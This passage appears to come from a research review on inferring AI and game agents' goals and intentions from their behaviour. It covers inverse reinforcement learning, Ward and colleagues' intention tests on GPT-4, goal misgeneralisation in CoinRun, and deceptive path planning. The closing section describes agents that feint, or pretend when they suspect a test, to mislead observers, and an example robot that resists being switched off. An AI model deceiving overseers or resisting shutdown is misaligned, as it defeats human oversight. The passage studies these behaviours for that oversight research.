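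Raman and colleagues also report that the algorithm recovered the 112 bird attributes that people had picked from a list of 312. Taking the attributes that varied most gave the same list, so this result is weak evidence about decisions. As Havasi and colleagues explain, the hand-picked list consists of the attributes present in at least 10 per cent of the data, and a rule that favours variation will naturally find those.

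All these concepts describe an agent's own situation, not another agent's intentions. To choose intention concepts this way, the observer would need to know the value of its own actions under each intention its partner might have. Ni and colleagues' finer and coarser lists scored similarly, which suggests that many of their 44 distinctions would make little difference to the choice of policy.

### Checks for an intention classifier

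Each fault calls for its own check, and researchers have run some of these checks more often than others:

| Check | Fault it can reveal | Who has run it |
|---|---|---|
| Score each concept against a constant guess | skewed base rate | Matiisen and colleagues exposed a constant habit; Bush and colleagues used a score that penalises constant answers |
| Hide the partner, or keep the kitchen the same and change where the partner is going | shortcut | Rabinowitz and colleagues varied what the agent had seen; Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent in Pong |
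| Compare predicted concepts with true ones as sources of other information | leakage | Margeloiu and colleagues and Mahinpei and colleagues, on images |
| Try finer and coarser lists, and estimate completeness | missing concept | Ni and colleagues and Oguntola and colleagues varied the list; Havasi and colleagues estimated completeness, on birds and hospital data |
| Overwrite the concept and see whether behaviour changes as its name implies | unused or misnamed concept | Grupen, Zabounidis and colleagues, and Bush and colleagues, inside agents |
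| Repeat with other layers and random directions | unstable vector | Kim and colleagues; Bush and colleagues |

Ni and colleagues vary the list, but they report no constant-guess baseline and no other test for leakage. They could compute the baseline just by counting their existing labels. To test for the pot shortcut, they could train a second network on the same games with the partner erased from every observation. If it predicted "onion into the left pot" as well as the original did, the original's accuracy would not be evidence that it had used the partner's behaviour.

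## Whether behaviour can identify a goal

Even if an intention classifier always correctly predicted a cook's next action, such as putting an onion into the left pot, an observer might still not know why the cook was doing it. Two cooks can take the same action at every step but have different goals, which may lead them to act differently when circumstances change.

### Two cooks who act alike

Cook A wants soup delivered. Cook B wants full pots and does not care about soup. While the pots need onions, both cooks bring onions. Bayes' rule, written with odds, gives the effect of watching them:

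P(A | behaviour) / P(B | behaviour) = [ P(A) / P(B) ] × [ P(behaviour | A) / P(behaviour | B) ]

If the observer starts at 50:50 between the two cooks, and each would bring an onion with probability 0.95, the ratio of those probabilities is 1 and the odds stay even. A hundred more such trips would not change the odds, because each trip multiplies them by 1.

An observer can tell the cooks apart with an environment intervention, which means changing the world around an agent to see whether its behaviour changes. Here the observer fills both pots by hand. Cook A should now fetch a dish, while cook B has no reason to. If A does so with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, seeing a cook fetch a dish moves the odds from even to 9:1 in favour of A. A second, independent trial with the same result would move them to 81:1.

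The odds compare only the goals the observer has thought of. A third cook who likes carrying dishes would also fetch one, and the 9:1 odds for A over B don't account for that cook. A fixed list of next interactions contains none of these goals. It can record that one cook went for a dish and another did not, but someone has to fill the pots first and then work out what the difference means.

### Many goals for one policy

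Inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set always includes the function that is zero everywhere, because every policy then earns the same reward.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves an agent's preferences in the same order. Other rewards lead to the same behaviour only in the environment being observed, and an observer can tell them apart by watching optimal behaviour in enough different environments, as with the filled pots.

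That remedy requires the agent to act optimally, but people often do not. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped the requirement. They describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p, which is whatever turns R into the agent's policy π, so p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so no further observation could help. For any reward, some planner produces the observed policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output π.

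Most people would reject such a planner as contrived and look for the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. All the following pairs fit cook A perfectly:

| What the cook wants | How the cook plans |
|---|---|
| soup delivered | fairly well, with some typical human errors |
| nothing | follows one fixed policy regardless |
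| to take whatever action it does take in each state | picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| no soup delivered | like the cook in the top row, but aiming for the opposite of what it wants |

Simplicity does not pick out the sensible explanation. Any pair of goal and planner that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to produce the policy. The explanations in which the cook wants nothing, or wants to do what it does, need hardly any more than that, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The soup-hating cook is the sensible explanation with two minus signs added, so its program is about as long. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is longer than the contrived ones, because it has to specify exactly which errors the cook makes and how large they are. Their other results hold only for a "reasonable" programming language, a term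 with no agreed definition. They need this restriction because someone could invent a language in which the right pair is the shortest.

In the earlier inverse planning example, with β = 1, one step left raised the probability of the left pot to 0.88. With β = −1, the cook tends to choose worse actions over better ones, so the same step raises the probability of the right pot to 0.88. An observer who thinks the two values of β are equally likely stays at 50:50 between the pots, however many steps the cook takes. Filling the pots by hand doesn't help either, because a cook who hates soup but tends to choose worse actions also fetches a dish. The 9:1 odds relied on the assumption that cooks usually act to get what they want.

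People often agree on what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must therefore share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, which they could not have learned from behaviour alone. An observer can build in the same assumptions, and this seems safe enough when the agent is a cook. Assumptions that are only slightly wrong are a harder problem. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly how much ambiguity remains under each of the standard models of behaviour, and how far a real agent can depart from each model before the inferred reward is faulty.

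### Predicting behaviour in a new setting

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that knowing an agent's goal is often not enough to predict what it will do next, because its choices also depend on what it believes. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility, that the observer can see this utility in the data, and that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the setting where it was observed. They then ask which decisions the observer can rule out in a new setting.

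One example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. In the observed population, 40 per cent of patients have a certain blood-pressure reading. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half of them. The hospital wants to use the AI for people who take a second drug, which gives everyone that reading. Treatment 1 did better among patients who already had the reading, but the data do not show what the AI believes would happen to the other 60 per cent, who have never had it. In one model that fits all the data, treatment 1 would work for 80 per cent of the whole population and treatment 0 for 20 per cent, so the AI would choose treatment 1. In another that fits equally well, the figures are 40 and 80 per cent, so the AI would choose treatment 0.

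For this simple case, the condition for ruling out treatment 0 is

P₁(success and reading) − P₀(success and reading) > 1 − P(reading)

where the subscript is the treatment. The left side is the lead that treatment 1 has among patients who already had the reading. The right side is the share who did not, for whom treatment 1 might always fail and treatment 0 always work. Here the lead is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and the unknown share is 0.6, so the observer can rule out nothing. If 90 per cent of patients already had the reading and the treatments worked equally well for them as before, the lead would be 0.45 and the unknown share 0.1, and the observer could be sure that the AI would choose treatment 1.

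This supports the common-sense rule that behaviour predicts best in situations close to those already observed. But if the agent learns that something has changed and nobody can specify how, past behaviour rules out no decision. The same is true if the agent has adopted a goal of its own whose relation to the observed utility is unknown. When Bellot and colleagues assume that the AI's private measure of health is positive in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the official measure is, past behaviour again provides some information, though less than when the two measures are identical.

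An observer could never conclude from behaviour that an agent intends to be unfair, if intending to be fair means believing that a person's outcome would be the same had that person belonged to another group. Any behaviour is compatible with perfect fairness in this sense.

More varied tests narrow the possibilities. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a result for an agent tested under many small interventions, such as fixing one variable in the environment or hiding part of what the agent sees. If the agent's utility is known and it always does nearly as well as possible, its choices determine an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that affect that utility. The model's error shrinks to zero as the agent's choices approach the best possible. So beliefs can be inferred from behaviour when the goal is known, but an observer of an unfamiliar agent knows neither. *A Behavioural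 and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also examines an agent's internal representations, so that its actions can be judged against what it believes instead of what is true.

### Guaranteeing an outcome

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention using interventions on the environment. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if another action would be just as good for the agent, were the outcome guaranteed under that action too. In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the insurance money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it, even though he knew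 it would happen.

Suppose, for illustration, that the money is worth 100 to Bob and the garage is worth 60. Burning the garage gains him 40, and leaving it alone gains him nothing. If he were guaranteed the money either way, leaving the garage alone would gain him 100, so he would not burn it. If the car were certain to be destroyed either way, leaving the garage alone would still gain him nothing, so he would still burn it.

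An agent may have several reasons for an action, none of which is enough alone. Suppose Alice donates to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction. Each benefit is worth 3 to her, and the donation costs 5. If someone guarantees her one benefit whether or not she donates, the other two are still worth 6, so she donates. If someone guarantees two, only 3 remains, so she does not. Ward and colleagues therefore count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes whose guarantee would change the decision, provided no smaller part of the set would do so. Each of the three benefits belongs to such a pair. The charity's newsletter, which Alice also receives, belongs to no such set, because adding it to a pair makes no difference.

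This definition depends on the agent's own beliefs and utility, which an observer can't see. The behavioural version, Definition 13 in the paper's longer edition, replaces them with what the agent does. M is a causal model of the environment, and Γ(M) is the policy the agent follows in it. The observer picks a set of outcomes Y and a set of circumstances W, and fixes the outcomes in those circumstances at the values the agent's normal policy would produce. Let M(Y, W) be the altered environment. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome in Y, in the circumstances W, if

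Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M(Y, W))

and no smaller choice of Y or W would also change the policy. In short, the agent intended the outcome if it acts differently once the outcome is certain. The observer does not need to know the agent's goal beforehand.

Theorem 14 gives two conditions under which this test agrees with the agent's own reasons. The agent must choose the best policy under every intervention, and it must prefer its usual policy to the alternative only when that policy is strictly better. The second condition excludes acting out of habit. For example, a cook who would neither gain nor lose by bringing another onion might bring it anyway, and the test would then miss an intention the cook had.

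The first condition is much stronger. It assumes the rationality that Armstrong and Mindermann show cannot be inferred from behaviour, so the two papers do not contradict each other. It also requires the agent to know about the guarantee. If the observer fills the left pot while the cook is out of sight, the cook will keep heading for it, and the observer will wrongly conclude that the cook never intended to fill it. A badly trained agent can produce the opposite error. If it has never started a game with two full pots, it may wander about in confusion, and the observer may mistake this change in behaviour for evidence of what it intended. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the behavioural definition can attribute intentions to a very broad range of systems. A thermostat, for instance, would switch off the heating if something else kept the room warm.

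*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a doctoral thesis, proposes a graded measure for agents with no explicit goals. It first calculates the agent's agency over an outcome, which is the probability of the outcome when the agent does its best to achieve it minus the probability when it does its best to avoid it. If a cook could raise the probability of a delivery to 0.9 or lower it to 0.1, its agency is 0.8 and its behaviour is informative. If a partner will serve the soup whatever the cook does, the cook's agency is close to zero and the delivery is no evidence about the cook. A second measure, the intention quotient, is close to 1 when the agent's behaviour looks strongly intentional. Like Montese's potential intention, this separates what an agent tries to do from what its surroundings allow, but the observer must still specify which outcome to test.

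### Tests on a language model

Ward and colleagues applied their test to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, by adding to a prompt a sentence that made some outcome certain. When a user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the definition, GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek medical help.

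In another case, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When the user asked about breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit, but it stopped hinting once the user had mentioned a banana. It kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple instead. This is a useful control because it shows that a change in the user's message was not enough to change GPT-4's strategy. The researchers then told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first tried to elicit "monkey" and, once it succeeded, moved on to "banana", as an agent would if it intended the first word as a means to the second.

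The method failed in the last case. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive from French into English, but refused when the user named the explosive and added that they already knew how to make it. Because GPT-4 behaved differently once the user was certain to have this knowledge, the definition implies that it had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues consider two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, in which case it had no such intention. Or it may have recognised them all along, and the explicit mention shifted its priorities from being helpful to avoiding harm.

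Either way, the added sentence gave the model information as well as guaranteeing an outcome. The ambulance might have done the same, by suggesting that the emergency is real. A better experiment would include sentences that give the same information without guaranteeing anything, and would repeat each prompt many times. The paper presents these cases as demonstrations, with a single exchange for each, so they show that the test can be run on a language model but not how often the test gives the right answer.

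### Means, ends and side effects

Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent that intends an end also intends the necessary steps towards it. In their example, a robot that intends to fetch coffee also intends to get the beans, work the machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off first. If any of these were certain to happen anyway, the robot would not need to act to bring it about.

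This means that filling the pots by hand, taken alone, shows that both cooks intended full pots. Each stops bringing onions. To find out which cook wanted full pots for their own sake, the observer needs a further intervention, such as guaranteeing that the usual number of soups will reach the counter whatever the cook does:

| Cook | Pots already full | Deliveries guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| A, who wants soup delivered | stops bringing onions and fetches a dish | stops bringing onions |
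| B, who wants full pots | stops bringing onions | carries on bringing onions |

Training can also lead an agent to pursue something that was only a means to its reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes where it had to collect keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. The mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless and collecting them delayed its reward.

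A fixed concept set with entries for taking a key and opening a chest would record this hoarding correctly in the new mazes, but in the training mazes it would record only sensible behaviour. Adding a concept such as "wants keys for their own sake" does not help if its labels come from recorded play, as Ni and colleagues' labels do, because nothing in the recordings shows when the label applies. In a simulator, researchers could get such labels by running each practice partner twice, once normally and once with the outcome guaranteed, and checking whether the two runs differ.

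Side effects pose a similar problem. A cook who carries an onion through a narrow passage may block a partner for three steps. If a concept called "blocks the partner" is labelled from what happened, it would be 1 whether or not the cook meant to get in the way, so even a perfect classifier would predict only obstruction, not intent. To test whether the cook meant to block the partner, the observer could close the passage to the partner with a movable counter. A cook who only wanted to reach the pot would still take the same route, even though it no longer blocked the partner.

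### Goals that separate only outside training

The best-known case of two goals producing the same behaviour in training comes from the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and enemies, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they placed the coin randomly, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding obstacles skilfully. They called this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent had kept its abilities but appeared to pursue something other than the coin.

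Even then, the agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of each level rather than simply running right. Further experiments by Langosco and colleagues favoured running right. In a maze game, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, so the goal could have been either the colour or the shape. When they then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time.

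Success rates alone can hide the failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, an agent trained in the same way got a displaced coin in 59 per cent of levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. An agent can get the coin without aiming for it, because the coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. The trained agent's behaviour in one level was more telling. It jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it, while an agent trained by another method went back for the coin.

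Ward and colleagues use these earlier results as a test of intention. The usual agent does not change course when the coin is right in front of it, so they conclude that it never intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied positions does change course, so they conclude that it did intend to get the coin. These conclusions are plausible, but moving the coin does not quite guarantee that the agent gets it, since the agent still has to collect it. In the training levels of Langosco and colleagues, reaching the coin also ended the episode, which would stop any agent from running on. The clearest evidence of intention is therefore a detour towards the coin, rather than what happens once the agent has it. Ward and colleagues also note that a full test would check every minimal set of outcomes, which is infeasible because even a list of 44 outcomes has more than 17 trillion subsets.

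A little variety in training can greatly reduce the problem. Langosco and colleagues did this by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected them anywhere in the level.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain when rare exceptions are enough to stop an agent learning the wrong goal. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is best for the wrong goal does clearly badly on the intended one. Suppose 1 per cent of training levels are distinguishing, and scores run from 0 to 1. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may accept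 it. Their remedy is to keep choosing the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If an agent ignores the coin, for example, it is soon trained only on levels where the coin has been moved. They prove that if an agent's performance under this selection is within 0.01 of the best any policy can achieve, its score is also within 0.01 of the best possible on any later mix of those levels. The proof requires that the distinguishing levels are available in training, with a correct reward. In practice, current versions of the method reduced goal misgeneralisation but did not always prevent it.

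An observer is in much the same position as the training process. Suppose the observer's concept set contains both "take the coin" and "reach the end". The two happen together in every training level, so their labels are identical at every step and no classifier can learn to separate them from those recordings. The same concept set works well once somebody moves the coin and labels the new games. For the maze agent, more data would not help if the concept set included "go to the yellow line" but had no concept for yellow things in general, because the set would not contain the agent's goal.

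Access to the agent's activations might give an earlier warning. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Methods based on the agent's internal state asked for help only after the agent had already made mistakes, and further investigation suggested that this state did not represent the coin at all. If probes in the training levels detect other objects but not the coin, there is reason to doubt that the coin is the goal, even before anyone has moved it. This is not proof, since a linear probe can miss information.

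### Agents that mislead the observer

The agents discussed so far are indifferent to what the observer concludes, but in deceptive path planning the agent tries to reach its goal while hiding which goal that is. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) describes the usual methods, which are to take an ambiguous route that suits several goals or to exaggerate by heading towards a false one. Its observer watches passively and assumes that agents take the best path to their goals.

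Such an observer works well on honest cooks but is easy to fool. Suppose the cook, midway between the two pots, wants the right-hand one but takes two steps left first. With β = 1, the observer's probability for the left pot rises to 0.98, as before, then falls to 0.5 when the cook returns to the middle. The observer doesn't favour the right-hand pot until the fifth step, with two steps to go. The feint adds four steps, and the observer is considerably confident in the wrong pot for the first three steps of the walk.

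An observer that expects feints will discount what it sees. Suppose both goals are equally likely, cooks who want the left pot always start left, and cooks who want the right pot start left with probability q. After a step left, the probability of the left pot is

1 / (1 + q)

which is 1 if nobody feints, 0.67 if half do and 0.5 if all do. A cook who always feints therefore gains less from each feint, and still pays for the extra steps. Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning*, analyse this kind of contest as a game between an attacker with a secret target and a defender who must decide where to place its defences. They look for an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. The attacker's solution is to choose at random between shortest and longer paths, balancing deception against the cost of delay.

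The observer can also intervene, but a deceptive agent can plan for that too. Most research on deceptive planning assumes that the observer cannot interfere. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) lets the observer change the agent's environment. In the kitchen, an observer might fill the left pot to see whether the cook still heads towards it. A cook who suspects a test could turn away and pretend to be disappointed, and the observer would wrongly conclude that the cook had wanted to fill the left pot. Ward and colleagues' definition can in principle handle this if the causal model includes the observer's beliefs. The observer could then make sure that it will be mistaken whatever the cook does, for instance by visibly committing to the view that the left pot is the goal, and see whether the cook stops pretending. If so, misleading the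 observer was one of the outcomes the cook intended. The test fails if the model leaves out the cook's interest in being misread.

A fixed concept set could predict where a deceptive cook will end up if the practice partners feint in the same way. Next-interaction labels count the two steps to the left as part of the trip to the right-hand pot, so a network trained on enough feints will learn that those steps are weak evidence of the cook's destination. It would still have no output for the attempt to mislead. Training a concept for that would require labels from an agent whose aims the researchers already know, such as the good agents that Oguntola and colleagues rewarded for keeping an adversary away from their target. Even a well-trained classifier would go out of date if the agent changed its feints in response. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and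 colleagues, 2026) studies repeated encounters with an observer that keeps learning, where neither side can rely on the other to behave as it did before.
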